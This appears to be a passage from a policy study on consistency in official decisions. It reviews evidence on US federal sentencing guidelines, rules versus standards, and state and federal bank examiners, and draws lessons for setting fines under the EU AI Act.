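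### How the federal guidelines work

Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act in 1984 with support from both parties. Liberals objected that similar offenders received unequal treatment, and conservatives also thought that many judges were too lenient. The act abolished parole for future offenders and created the U.S. Sentencing Commission to write binding guidelines, which applied to crimes committed from November 1987.

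The guidelines centre on a table with 43 rows for the seriousness of the crime and six columns for the offender's criminal record, as Rhodes, Kling and colleagues (2015) explain in *Federal Sentencing Disparity*. To find the row, the judge starts with a fixed level for the type of crime, then adds or subtracts levels for listed facts, such as the use of a weapon, the amount of money or drugs, and an admission of guilt. Each box in the table gives a sentencing range in months. The top of the range can exceed the bottom by at most 25% or six months, whichever is greater.

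For example, robbery starts at level 20, where the range is 33 to 41 months for an offender with little or no record and 70 to 87 months for one with the longest record. A judge who could once choose any sentence up to 20 years now had a range of eight months for an offender with little or no record.

Judges could leave the range in two situations. If an offender had helped to prosecute other people, the prosecutor could ask for a lower sentence, which happened in nearly 20% of cases by the mid-1990s. Judges could also go above or below the range if a case had important features that the Commission had not adequately considered, and they did so in another 10 to 12% of cases. They had to state their reasons, and the defence could appeal against a departure upwards and the prosecution against one downwards. Appeal courts could therefore enforce the guidelines against a judge who simply disagreed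 with them.

Even rules this detailed left room for disagreement. *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, 1999) describes a small study of the probation officers who calculate the guideline range for judges. A random sample of 46 officers received the same account of a drug conspiracy with four defendants, and they disagreed about how much of the group's drug dealing to attribute to each one. For the least important member, their calculations produced sentences from one to five years. The Commission clarified the rule on attributing drug dealing later in 1992, the year the study appeared.

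### The effect of binding guidelines

The Commission's own early evaluation, published in 1991, reported very large reductions in disparity. It compared offenders from 1985 with similar offenders from 1989 and 1990, after the guidelines had taken full effect. For unarmed bank robbers with previous convictions, Hofer and colleagues quote a gap between the 10th and 90th percentile sentences of 138 months in 1985 and 26 months under the guidelines. For heroin dealers with no record, the gap fell from 78 months to 28.

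These results show that judges followed the guidelines, but they are weaker evidence on whether judges agreed more about what similar offenders deserved. The Commission had treated offenders as similar if they matched on the facts that the guidelines count. If earlier judges had given weight to other facts, such as an offender's family or prospects, their reasonable distinctions would have looked like disparity. Anderson and colleagues make this objection, and add that such comparisons cannot separate differences between judges from unrecorded differences between cases.

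The change was also smaller in time actually served. Before 1987, the parole board had already evened out some of the judges' differences by using its own guidelines, which had a similar grid. The Commission found that variation in the time offenders could expect to spend in prison fell by a statistically significant amount in only three of its eight groups.

Anderson and colleagues could compare judges without matching offenders because many federal courthouses assign new cases at random. In some, clerks drew judges' names from a deck of cards. Anderson and colleagues interviewed clerks and tested whether the judges in each office had received similar mixes of drug, violent, fraud and other cases. They kept only the 26 offices that passed, with 77,201 cases from July 1981 to December 1993, out of more than 285,000 nationally.

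Directly comparing the judges' average sentences would still have exaggerated the disparity, because even equally strict judges have different averages by chance. Anderson and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to all the cases. It assumes that the logarithms of the judges' true averages follow a bell curve around the average for their office, with standard deviation σ. Individual sentences vary around each judge's true average, and a separate term covers the many cases that end without prison. This let them estimate σ, the spread between judges, without counting chance differences between caseloads.

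The expected gap between two randomly chosen judges in the same office, as a share of the average sentence, is then:

expected gap = 2 × [2Φ(σ/√2) − 1]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value. For example, if σ is 0.15, the expected gap is about 17%. Correcting for chance lowers the estimated gap for 1986 and 1987 from about 31% in the judges' raw averages to 17% in the model.

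The 17% gap was equivalent to 4.9 months. For 1988 to 1993, Anderson and colleagues estimated a gap of 11%, or 3.9 months. The gap shrank by about a third as a percentage but only a fifth in months, because sentences had become longer. The average sentence across all cases, counting acquittals and dismissals as zero, rose from 29 months to 35.

The size of the fall depends on the comparison. Among judges who served both before and after the change, Anderson and colleagues found that the gap fell from 17 or 18% to between 8 and 13%. The smallest estimated fall, to 13%, was too small to rule out chance.

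It is also unclear how much of the fall the guidelines caused. Disparity may have begun to decline before November 1987, although the earlier drop was not statistically significant. In 1986 Congress introduced high minimum sentences for drug crimes, which judges could not normally go below, and Anderson and colleagues suspect these contributed substantially. But about half the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 fell outside the guidelines, mostly because the crimes predated them, so the early figures may understate the effect. The fall from 17% to 11% is best read as the combined result of the guidelines and the minimum sentences, measured partly before the guidelines covered all cases.

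### A smaller share of a larger total

Hofer and colleagues, two of whom worked for the Sentencing Commission, also relied on random assignment, but measured how much of all the variation in sentences came from the identity of the judge. They compared 1984 and 1985 with 1994 and 1995, when the guidelines had been fully in place for several years. Their strictest comparison uses 42 judges in nine cities who were active in both periods. A wider one covers 41 cities and includes some judges who served in only one period.

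| | 1984–85 | 1994–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's share of variation, nine cities | 2.32% | 1.24% |
| Judge's effect in months, nine cities | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Judge's share of variation, 41 cities | 2.40% | 1.64% |
| Judge's effect in months, 41 cities | 8.9 | 9.7 |
| City's share of variation, 41 cities | 1.81% | 5.64% |

In the nine cities, the judge's share of the variation in sentences fell by almost half, but the judge's effect in months hardly changed. Hofer and colleagues converted the share into months by multiplying it by the total variance of sentences and taking the square root. Their figures imply that the standard deviation of all sentences in these cities rose from about 52 months to about 68, so judges explained a smaller part of a larger total. In the 41 cities, the judge's effect in months rose slightly.

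Differences between judges can matter to defendants even when they explain only a small share of the variation in sentences. In a court that handles both petty thefts and large drug conspiracies, most of the variation should come from the crimes, so even a large difference between judges will look small as a percentage. The same would be true of AI fines if authorities dealt with both minor labelling breaches and banned systems. A researcher who found that the identity of the authority explained only 2% of the variation in fines should still ask how large the differences between authorities were in euros.

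The months in the table are not comparable with the 4.9 and 3.9 months that Anderson and colleagues estimated. Hofer and colleagues included only people convicted of felonies, whose average sentences are longer. They also measured a typical distance from the average rather than the gap between two judges, and their measure does not remove chance differences between caseloads in the same way.

The guidelines worked unevenly across crimes. The judge's share of the variation fell from 7.5% to 4.6% in drug cases, but rose from 5.9% to 10.4% in immigration cases and from 15.8% to 18.9% in robbery cases. The larger share for cities is harder to interpret, because clerks assign cases at random within a city but not between cities. Prosecutors in one city may have brought more serious drug cases than those in another.

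Most of these figures concern level noise, and Hofer and colleagues call the differences between judges' averages the "tip of the iceberg". They also measured one part of pattern noise, whether judges' relative severity depended on the type of crime. This explained 6.9% of the variation after the guidelines in the nine cities, up from 5.2%, but 4.8% in the 41 cities, down from 6.0%. The natural way to find out more would be to repeat the 1974 study under the guidelines, but Hofer and colleagues doubted that the comparison would work because the old files might lack facts that the guidelines require.

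### What happened when the guidelines became advisory

In *United States v. Booker* (January 2005), the Supreme Court ruled that the binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial because they allowed facts found only by a judge to raise a sentence. The Court fixed this by making the guidelines advisory. Judges must still calculate the range and consider it, but may choose another sentence.

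Three decisions in 2007 then clarified how closely appeal courts could hold judges to the guidelines. *Rita* allowed appeal courts to presume that a sentence within the range was reasonable. *Gall* barred them from presuming that a sentence outside it was unreasonable, and required them to defer to the sentencing judge. *Kimbrough* let judges sentence outside the range because they disagreed with the Commission's policy, even in a typical case.

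*Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang 2013) summarises Ryan Scott's study of ten judges in the Boston courthouse. The judge's effect on sentence length almost doubled after *Booker* made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory. In cases without a mandatory minimum, sentences from the lenient and harsh judges differed by more than two years on average. The disparity grew partly because judges used their new freedom to very different degrees. Some continued to go below the guideline range about as often as before, in around 16% of cases, while others did so in as many as 53%.

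Ten judges in one courthouse may not be typical, so Yang assembled national data for 2000 to 2009 and again relied on random assignment. Before *Booker*, a defendant whose judge was one standard deviation harsher than average received 2.6 more months in prison. After *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, the difference was 5.3 months. If judges' severity follows a bell curve, about one judge in six is at least one standard deviation harsher than average.

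Those two figures come from Yang's working paper, which describes a dataset of more than 600,000 defendants. The version published the following year, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014), covers almost 400,000 but also concludes that the disparity doubled. It attributes part of the rise to Democratic appointees and female judges, who were more likely to use their new freedom. Prosecutors also contributed by bringing charges with mandatory minimum sentences unevenly.

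In *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019), the Sentencing Commission compared judges in 30 large cities over the thirteen years after *Booker*. It calculated how far each judge's sentences were, on average, above or below the bottom of the guideline range, and compared this with the city's average. The method accounts for differences in the seriousness of cases if the guidelines measure seriousness correctly, but it misses any disagreement about which range applies.

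The gap between the harshest and most lenient judge in a city averaged 18.2 percentage points from 2005 to 2007, 23.7 points from 2007 to 2011, and 27.6 points from 2011 to 2017. The Commission reports that the gap grew in 25 of the 30 cities. The standard deviation between judges, which depends less on the two extremes, rose from 5.8 points to 7.7 and then 8.3 in the 27 cities with at least five judges. The standard deviation increased much less after 2011 than before.

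Behind the averages, the gap between judges varies widely by courthouse. In the last period, the harshest and most lenient judges were 63.8 points apart in Philadelphia and 6.9 points apart in Oklahoma City, according to a Commission summary. Oklahoma City's gap had been 32.1 points in the first period, the legal news service Law360 reported. As the judges there moved closer together, they also moved away from the guidelines, and their average sentence fell from 1% below the bottom of the range to more than 19% below it. The city had only six or seven judges, so one judge leaving could change the result. Still, the result shows that advisory guidelines do not always push judges apart.

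### State courts and other countries

Several US states introduced sentencing guidelines before the federal government did, but researchers have studied them less. Minnesota's guidelines reduced disparity at first, according to the independent evaluations that Hofer and colleagues reviewed. Some of the gain later disappeared, and plea bargaining remained a source of unequal treatment. In Pennsylvania, regional differences remained after the state introduced guidelines. Like the federal results, these findings suggest that guidelines bring a moderate improvement but do not reduce every kind of inconsistency.

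The system in England and Wales falls between the binding and advisory American ones. Courts must follow any relevant guideline unless doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice, but the ranges are much wider than the American 25%. *Enhancing Consistency in Sentencing* (2014), by the criminologists Jose Pina-Sánchez and Robin Linacre, compared assault sentences before and after a new guideline took effect in 2011 and found that similar cases received more consistent sentences afterwards. This comparison is weaker than random assignment, because some of the remaining variation may reflect case details missing from the data. It is still useful evidence that a guideline can make sentences more consistent without confining judges to narrow ranges.

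### How much depends on binding force

The American studies use different measures, but converting the results to one measure makes them easier to compare. If judges' severity follows a bell curve, the expected gap between two randomly chosen judges is about 1.13 times the standard deviation. Yang's standard deviations of 2.6 and 5.3 months then correspond to expected gaps of about 2.9 and 6.0 months. Anderson and colleagues already report expected gaps.

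The expected gap was about 4.9 months before the guidelines, 3.9 months in their early years, 2.9 months shortly before *Booker*, and 6.0 months after the 2007 decisions. The samples and methods differ, so only large changes are informative. The clearest change is the doubling after *Booker*, which Yang measured with one method on one set of data. The fall after 1987 is smaller and harder to separate from other changes in the law.

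Measured in months, judges seem to have been at least as far apart after 2007 as before the guidelines, but the advisory guidelines may still have had some effect. Sentences had grown longer, and a gap of 6.0 months is about 12% of a four-year sentence, compared with the 17% that Anderson and colleagues found for 1986 and 1987. The Commission's figures also suggest some remaining influence. From 2011 to 2017, the standard deviation between judges in the same city was 8.3 points, while the 1986–87 estimate implies about 15% of the average sentence. The true difference between the two periods is probably smaller, because the Commission's measure takes the calculated range as given and so makes judges look closer than they are.

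The timing suggests that appeals mattered as much as whether the guidelines were formally binding. The guidelines became advisory in January 2005, but the Commission's figures show less disparity in the first three years after that than after *Gall* required appeal courts to defer to sentencing judges. A judge who sentenced outside the range in 2006 faced a much higher risk of being overturned on appeal than one who did so in 2008.

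Habit is another possible explanation. Judges who had spent years under binding guidelines may have needed time to use their new freedom, and Yang found that judges appointed after *Booker* followed the guidelines less closely than experienced colleagues. Divine, a legal scholar, expected disparity to keep growing as the influence of the old system faded. The Commission's figures only partly fit this prediction, since the increase in disparity slowed after 2011. If appeals were the main cause, stronger review could quickly bring judges closer again, but if habit was the main cause, advisory guidelines would lose influence with each new generation of officials even if the courts changed nothing.

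Sentencing guidelines in the United States are advisory, but a judge must still calculate the guideline range before every sentence, and an error in the calculation can be grounds for appeal. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act's bans are also advisory, and they only help authorities decide whether a system is banned, not how large the fine should be.

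## When does consistency make decisions worse?

If the Commission published a scale of fines for banned AI systems, fines in the 27 countries would probably move closer together. The fines would be better only if the scale also suited the cases.

### Noise and misfit

Suppose that each case has one right fine. An official's fine can miss it in two ways. Officials as a group may set the wrong amount on average for that case, which is bias, and the individual official may depart from the group's average, which is noise. Squaring the distance between each fine and the right one, then averaging over officials and cases, gives:

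average squared error = average squared bias + total noise²

The two parts add up because officials' departures from their own average cancel out. Error here is measured in money, whereas Fischman estimated the share of decisions that were wrong. Squaring gives large mistakes extra weight, so one fine that is €2 million off counts as much as four that are each €1 million off.

A guideline usually reduces noise, but it also moves fines away from what the facts of particular cases call for, which adds to the bias. It therefore improves decisions only if it reduces squared noise by more than it increases squared bias.

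Suppose half of all cases deserve a fine of €1 million and half deserve €3 million. A flat fine of €2 million has no noise and is right on average, but it is €1 million too high in half the cases and €1 million too low in the rest. Officials with full discretion who are right on average in each type of case have no bias, so noise is their only source of error. Measured by average squared error, they do better than the flat fine if their noise has a standard deviation below €1 million, and worse if it is above.

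A guideline with a range falls in between. Suppose each official misjudges every case by the same amount, too high half the time and too low the other half, and that the guideline moves any fine outside the range to its nearest edge. The average squared errors are then:

| Size of misjudgement | No guideline | Range of €1m to €3m | Range of €1.5m to €2.5m | Flat €2m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0.25 million | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 1 |
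| €0.5 million | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 1 |
| €1 million | 1 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 1 |

The wide range does better than full discretion in every row because it rules out only fines that are wrong for every case. The flat fine does better than the wide range only when misjudgements exceed about €1.4 million. The narrow range helps careless officials but harms careful ones, because it excludes both correct fines. The wide range works this well only because its author knew the lowest and highest fines that any case deserved. If a new kind of case deserved €6 million, the same range would cap the fine at €3 million and add a squared error of at least 9 each time.

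The sentencing studies measured noise but not bias, so they don't show whether guidelines improved sentences. Critics of the federal guidelines argue, for three main reasons, that those guidelines did not.

### Unlike cases treated alike

The original federal sentencing guidelines set the sentence for selling LSD by the weight of the "mixture or substance" that contained the drug. A sugar cube weighs far more than a square of blotting paper, so the sentence depended heavily on how the dealer packaged the doses. *Disparity* (Alschuler 2005) compares dealers who sold the same quantity of the drug. Those who used sugar cubes faced sentences three times as severe as those who used blotting paper, seven times as severe as those who used gelatin, and nineteen times as severe as those who sold the drug pure. The rule also treated two dealers with the same total weight as alike, even if one had sold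 many more doses. The appeals judge Richard Posner wrote that this made "about as much sense as basing punishment on the weight of the defendant". The Supreme Court still upheld the rule in 1991.

Even a rule as mechanical as weighing did not guarantee consistency. In one case, an importer chemically bonded cocaine to the material of some suitcases. The federal appeals court in Boston counted the suitcases, except their metal fittings, as part of the drug's weight. Appeals courts elsewhere rejected that approach, which made the importer's sentence at least four years longer.

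Alschuler points out that a researcher could easily mistake the LSD rule for a success, because offenders with equal weights received more uniform sentences. Anderson and colleagues made essentially the same objection to the Sentencing Commission's 1991 evaluation.

Defenders of guidelines can reply that a published mistake is easier to correct than a private one. The Commission later changed the LSD guideline to count doses and adopted the other courts' view on the suitcases. One amendment corrected the calculation for every judge in the country, which would have been impossible if hundreds of judges had each followed their own habits. This is a good reply, but it depends on how quickly whoever wrote the guideline notices the problem and whether they have the power to fix it. The Commission could not change the mandatory minimum sentences set by Congress, which still depended on the weight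 of the sugar or paper when Alschuler wrote in 2005.

Another safeguard is to let officials depart from the guideline in unusual cases. Binding sentencing guidelines allowed this, but appeals courts nearly always reversed judges who departed to even out the sentences of people convicted together of the same crime. The definition of an unusual case was also disputed. In testimony to Congress, Saris (2011), then chair of the Commission, described two statutes in tension. One directed the Commission to treat characteristics such as family ties as generally inappropriate grounds for a sentence, while courts could read the other as directing judges to consider them. A sole parent and a childless offender with the same crime and record would therefore be treated alike under the first statute but might be treated differently under the second. Which is right depends on the purpose of the punishment,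 so it can't be determined from statistics.

### A shared starting point that is wrong

A guideline can also be wrong for nearly everyone in the same direction. Suppose the flat fine in the example with two kinds of case were €1 million instead of €2 million. It would be right for the minor cases and €2 million too low for the serious ones, so its average squared error would be 2. Officials with full discretion would do better unless their noise exceeded about €1.4 million.

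The Commission said it based its first guidelines on past practice, using detailed data from more than 10,000 offenders. According to Alschuler, it averaged only the sentences of people who went to prison, although more than 40% of federal offenders had received other sentences. Applying that average to everyone would greatly increase punishment. If 60 of 100 offenders had served an average of 30 months and the other 40 none, the average for all 100 would be 18 months. The Commission knew of the problem and lowered the figures where prison had been rare, but Alschuler calls the size of these reductions guesswork. He concludes that the guidelines reproduced earlier practice only for crimes so serious that nearly all offenders were already going to prison.

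Longer sentences may not be a mistake, since many in Congress thought judges had been too lenient. Guidelines also don't always raise penalties. *The Effects of Voluntary and Presumptive Sentencing Guidelines*, a study of American states, links their introduction to shorter sentences and to smaller differences between judges and between racial groups. Whether a shared bias makes penalties harsher or more lenient depends on who writes the guideline and what data they use.

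Officials may follow a wrong starting point even when they are free to ignore it. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, tested this using arithmetic mistakes made under Maryland's advisory sentencing guidelines. About one worksheet in ten contained a miscalculated recommendation, which let them separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the facts of the case. In drug and violent cases, sentences moved part of the way towards the mistaken recommendation. They found no such effect in property cases, perhaps because judges knew those cases well enough to rely on their own judgement. Few regulators have much experience of AI cases, so they may respond more like the judges in drug cases. A badly chosen starting fine could then influence them even if it were only advisory.

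Shared mistakes are also harder to notice. In *Booker Rules*, Baron-Evans and Stith (2012) explain that Congress expected judges' reasons for sentencing outside the guideline range to show the Commission where its guidelines were going wrong. They argue that strict enforcement on appeal suppressed reasoned departures, which deprived the Commission of this information. They also argue that both individual sentences and the Commission's rules improved once the guidelines became advisory. Baron-Evans worked for the federal public defenders, who favoured the advisory system, but the mechanism does not depend on her affiliation. If every official follows the same scale, their decisions provide no evidence about whether another scale would work better.

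### Discretion that moves to prosecutors

Limiting one official's discretion can increase another's power. American prosecutors choose the charges, and more than 95% of federal convictions follow a guilty plea, usually after bargaining. Before 1987, a judge who thought a charge too harsh could often compensate with a lighter sentence. Once binding sentencing guidelines took effect that year, the charge and the facts agreed in the plea bargain largely fixed the sentencing range. Prosecutors already had almost unlimited discretion, but their choices now determined more of the sentence. Legal scholars call this "hydraulic" discretion because limiting it in one part of the system shifts it to another.

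Starr and Rehavi's *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (2013) collects evidence that mandatory sentencing shifted power from judges to prosecutors. Guilty pleas rose from 87% of federal convictions to 97% by 2004. In a 1996 survey, about three quarters of district judges and chief probation officers said that prosecutors had the most influence on the final sentence. Judges could in theory reject the facts in a plea agreement, but only 8% said they checked the facts behind such agreements somewhat or very often, and a quarter said they never did.

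The shift matters because prosecutors' choices are less visible than judges'. A judge must give reasons for a sentence, and either side may be able to appeal. A prosecutor who leaves out a charge usually doesn't explain the decision to anyone outside the office. Starr and Rehavi repeat a former chief prosecutor's story about an assistant who wanted to drop a gun charge against a drug dealer because the man had grown up on a farm and owned a rifle like everyone else there. Such a charge adds at least five years to a sentence.

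Starr and Rehavi also measured these decisions, comparing black and white men arrested for the same offence in the same district and accounting for age, the number of defendants and local conditions such as poverty. Prosecutors were nearly twice as likely to bring a charge with a mandatory minimum against the black men. Unrecorded differences between the cases may explain part of this gap, so Starr and Rehavi do not call it proof of discrimination.

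There is weaker evidence that guidelines themselves made prosecutors' decisions less equal, and discretion can shift to prosecutors without being used worse. A 1987 study of Minnesota found no significant change in racial differences in charging or plea bargaining after the state adopted guidelines, although differences between men and women in charging grew slightly. In Ohio, mandatory sentencing reduced racial differences in charge bargaining but increased them in sentencing. The rise in federal guilty pleas may also be partly due to the mandatory minimums that Congress passed in 1986, which strengthened prosecutors' position regardless of the guidelines.

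AI regulators decide for themselves whom to investigate and how to classify a system, so a rule that limits their discretion over fines can easily shift it to these earlier decisions. Suppose a binding scale required a fine of at least €5 million for a banned system. An authority that thought this excessive for a small vendor could accept that its facial-expression module measured attentiveness rather than emotion, and so was not banned, or close the case after an informal call. Published fines would become more consistent, but the important decision would be made earlier, where companies and researchers could no longer compare it.

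### Whether freer judges widened the racial gap

Supporters of binding guidelines argue that these rules protect defendants from prejudice as well as from chance. Racial disparity is a difference between groups of defendants, distinct from disparity between judges. Judges who were all equally prejudiced could agree with one another perfectly, so racial prejudice would mostly count as bias rather than noise in the formula.

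The Sentencing Commission reported that black men's sentences were 5.5% longer than those of comparable white men in the period just before *Booker*, 15.2% longer after it, and 19.5% longer after the Supreme Court gave judges more freedom in *Gall* and *Kimbrough*. An earlier version of the study had put the last figure at 23.3%. Starr and Rehavi found no increase, estimating that the unexplained gap fell from 12.7 months in 2003 to 10.6 months in 2009, a change small enough to be chance.

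Most of the disagreement comes from the definition of "comparable". The Commission compared men with the same recommended guideline sentence, which already reflects the charge, the plea bargain and the judge's findings of fact. Suppose prosecutors treat white defendants more harshly, so that their guideline sentences are 19.5% too high. A judge who gave black defendants sentences 19.5% longer relative to the guideline would cancel out the earlier unfairness. If prosecutors instead treat black defendants more harshly, the judge's extra 19.5% would add to the unfairness. The Commission's figure would be the same in both cases.

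Starr and Rehavi avoided this problem by linking the records of four federal agencies and comparing men who looked similar at arrest, based on the offence, criminal record and other characteristics. When they repeated the analysis on the same data with controls like the Commission's, the gap appeared to grow from 0.9 months to 4.2. This happened because the racial gap in recommended sentences had been shrinking, so the Commission's baseline had changed. By 2009 that gap was almost one level smaller on the guidelines' 43-level scale, and one level corresponds to about five months in the average case. The Commission also controlled for whether a judge had departed from the range, as Starr and Rehavi note, which removes from the comparison one of the main ways judges could treat defendants unequally.

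To find out whether *Booker* itself had an effect, they looked for a sudden break in the monthly figures in early 2005. Judges immediately began sentencing outside the range far more often, so any prejudice they had been unable to act on should have appeared quickly. The racial gap did not jump and may have narrowed a little. For a short time, though, prosecutors brought more mandatory-minimum charges against black defendants.

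This evidence is better than the Commission's on the total gap between similar arrestees, but the method detects immediate effects and would miss a change that took years. Courts were also already in confusion in the months before *Booker*, which makes the baseline less clear. Arrest records depend on the police, so the figures leave out any unfairness in whom they arrest. The Commission may still be right about the narrower question it measured, since the gap relative to the guideline range did grow. The data do not support the broader claim that binding guidelines had been protecting black defendants from judges.

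### What judges preferred

In early 2010 the Commission asked federal trial judges which system best achieves the purposes of sentencing. According to figures quoted by Baron-Evans and Stith, 75% chose the advisory guidelines then in force and 3% chose the earlier binding ones. Another 14% wanted binding guidelines with wider ranges, juries to decide the relevant facts, and fewer mandatory minimums, and 8% wanted no guidelines. beSpacific's *Federal Judges Surveyed on Criminal Sentencing* reports that 639 of 942 judges responded, and that those who did had sentenced about 79% of federal offenders in the previous two fiscal years.

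Judges have an interest in their own freedom, so their low support for binding guidelines is weak evidence that such guidelines worked badly. It is more informative that only 8% wanted to return to the unguided discretion that an earlier generation of judges had defended. The Commission, which had different interests, wanted tighter limits on judges. It asked Congress to require judges to give the guidelines substantial weight and appeals courts to defer to sentences within the range.

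### Precise rules and open standards

Legal theorists have asked the same question about laws in general. A rule, such as a speed limit, settles what the law requires before people act, while a standard, such as a duty to drive safely, leaves an official to decide afterwards. In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), the law professor Colin Diver compared three ways to decide when airline pilots must retire. The law could ground all pilots at 60, ground anyone who poses an "unreasonable risk of an accident", or use tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements.

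Diver judges such rules by three qualities. A transparent rule means the same thing to everyone, an accessible rule is easy to apply, and a congruent rule produces the results the rule-maker wanted. The age limit is transparent and accessible but grounds many safe pilots. The "unreasonable risk" test may fit the aim better, but different officials will read it differently. The tables could be both transparent and congruent, but they would be hard to use. Diver suggests measuring these qualities by having people apply a rule to hypothetical cases. Their agreement with one another would show how transparent the rule was, and their agreement with the rule-maker's own answers would show how congruent it was. A study that gives several regulators the same file measures only their agreement with one another, so it can show how transparent a rule is but not how congruent.

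Making a rule more precise may therefore "substitute errors of misspecification for errors of misapplication", in Diver's words. These two kinds of error correspond closely to misfit and noise in the formula. Precise rules take more work to write, because the author must gather information and settle disagreements in advance, but less work to apply. Diver expects precise rules where officials handle large numbers of disputes, and vaguer wording where a large group must agree on a text. The AI Act fits the second prediction, since the Parliament and 27 governments agreed on vague phrases such as "sufficiently representative".

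*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis, argues that the choice between a rule and a standard depends mainly on how often it will be used. If a precise rule costs €2 million more to write than a standard and saves €20,000 each time somebody uses it, it pays for itself after 100 uses. Uses include every company that consults the rule before acting and every case that reaches an official. But the rule must still fit the circumstances at the hundredth use. A rule that becomes outdated after 30 uses loses money, and it also produces wrong results if officials keep applying it.

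Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how complex the law is. A rule can be as detailed as the pilot tables, and a standard can require officials to look at only one fact. The LSD guideline went wrong because it counted weight instead of doses, and a rule written in advance could have counted doses just as easily. Some of the errors that critics blame on rules therefore come from crude rules, and a better rule could avoid them without giving officials more discretion.

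### Do AI cases recur?

Some breaches of the AI Act will be common and similar. A chatbot either tells users that they are talking to a machine or does not, and thousands of companies need to know how to comply. Missing documentation is a similar case. For such breaches, a precise rule with a starting fine based on the company's size should reduce inconsistency without making decisions much less suited to individual cases.

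Other cases change too quickly. The nudification ban requires "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, and a list of adequate safeguards written today could soon be useless against new workarounds. The ban itself is evidence of how quickly things change, because the EU had to add it within two years of the Act's entry into force. Recruitment software falls in between. Many vendors sell tools that rank CVs, so an authority can reuse its reasoning about them, but a tool that also conducts the interview would raise new questions.

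The number of cases a rule covers also depends on who shares it. An authority in a small country may see only a handful of hiring tools in a year, too few to justify writing its own detailed method. The work of writing one guideline for all 27 countries would serve many more cases and companies, but any mistake in the guideline would affect them too.

Large companies complicate the case for open standards. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models a regulator that does not know companies' compliance costs. Under a standard, the regulator can watch what companies do, infer their costs and then set a more suitable requirement. This works best when costs are uncertain and companies can adjust cheaply. But a company that is large relative to its market can influence the result, for example by doing less than it could afford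 to keep the requirement low. It cannot do this when a rule is fixed in advance. The risk is greatest for general-purpose models, where a few developers dominate, although uncertainty about costs and technology also favors a standard there, so neither approach is clearly better.

Diver expects penalty rules to be looser than rules about what is forbidden, because the right penalty varies with the offender, few officials set penalties, and the possible penalties are often modest. The EU has followed this pattern by leaving fines out of its guidelines on the bans. But the last two reasons fit the AI Act poorly, because its fines can range from nothing to 7% of worldwide turnover and officials in 27 countries will set most of them. Diver notes that the American agencies for workplace and mine safety, which have many inspectors and cases, adopted detailed penalty scales.

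## Do separate agencies supervising the same firms reach different verdicts?

The judges in the sentencing studies had the same employer and similar training, and those in one courthouse answered to the same appeal court. Authorities of different governments have none of these in common. To find out how much their decisions differ, researchers need two agencies that apply the same rules to the same firms, and the best example comes from American banking.

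### One bank, two examiners

A US bank can get its licence, or charter, from the federal government or from a state. Both the state's banking department and a federal agency supervise a state-chartered bank. The federal agency is either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures customers' deposits. Examiners visit the bank, read its documents, review its loans and meet its managers. They then rate its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The system is called CAMELS, after the initials.

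Examiners also give an overall rating on the same scale, using their own judgement to weight each part. A 1 or 2 means few concerns, while a 3 or worse brings closer supervision. The rating is confidential, but it affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it can merge or open branches.

Simply comparing the ratings that state and federal agencies give banks would be misleading, because banks can choose their supervisors. The mortgage lender Countrywide, for example, switched to a different federal regulator in 2007 after its existing ones questioned its property appraisals and one of its loan types.

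*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoided this problem by using a rotation between federal and state bank examiners that began with a 1994 law. To reduce paperwork, the law let federal agencies accept a state examination in place of their own. The two supervisors now take turns, usually every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks. Because the schedule determines which examiner comes next, a bank cannot pick the gentler one for a bad year. The paper compared each bank's federal ratings with its state ratings, after removing changes that affected all banks in the same quarter.

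The data cover 6,626 banks and about 45,000 examinations from 1996 to 2010. Only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination take part in the rotation, and most are small. The results therefore describe disagreement about apparently healthy local banks, not large banks or those already in trouble.

### How far apart the agencies were

On a five-point scale, federal examiners rated the same bank an average of 0.095 points worse than state examiners did. Because ratings rarely change, this gap is about a third of the typical variation in one bank's ratings over time. If the two agencies never differed by more than one grade, they disagreed on at least 9.5% of examinations. The true figure could be much higher, as with the limits that Fischman derived from decision rates.

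The changes in ratings show the same pattern:

| Rating changes, 1996–2010 | Made by federal examiners | Made by state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

Agarwal and colleagues describe federal examiners as almost twice as likely as state examiners to downgrade a bank. Their table shows a ratio of about 1.6 for all downgrades and 2.2 for serious ones. The Federal Reserve made 73% of the downgrades at the banks it shared with the states, while the FDIC made 60% at the banks it shared with them. The two federal agencies therefore also differed somewhat from each other, although they supervised different banks and the Federal Reserve's group was much smaller.

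State examiners partly reversed federal examiners' rating changes. After a first federal visit, downgrades exceeded upgrades by about seven for every hundred banks. At the state visit that followed, upgrades exceeded downgrades by about five. Average ratings therefore rose and fell depending on whether the examiner was state or federal, while slowly worsening over the years.

The gap was widest for management, at 0.119 points. This rating depends most on judgement, and examiners assess it partly from meetings. The gap was smaller but still present for capital (0.074), which examiners can largely read from the accounts, and for liquidity (0.057).

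Banks also behaved differently depending on who had examined them. After federal visits they reported small increases in bad loans and capital and small decreases in profits. Some of these figures began to change in the two quarters before a federal visit, which suggests that banks prepared for the stricter examiner. If so, the measured gap in ratings is probably smaller than the true gap, because banks had already made changes by the time federal examiners arrived.

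### Differences between individual examiners

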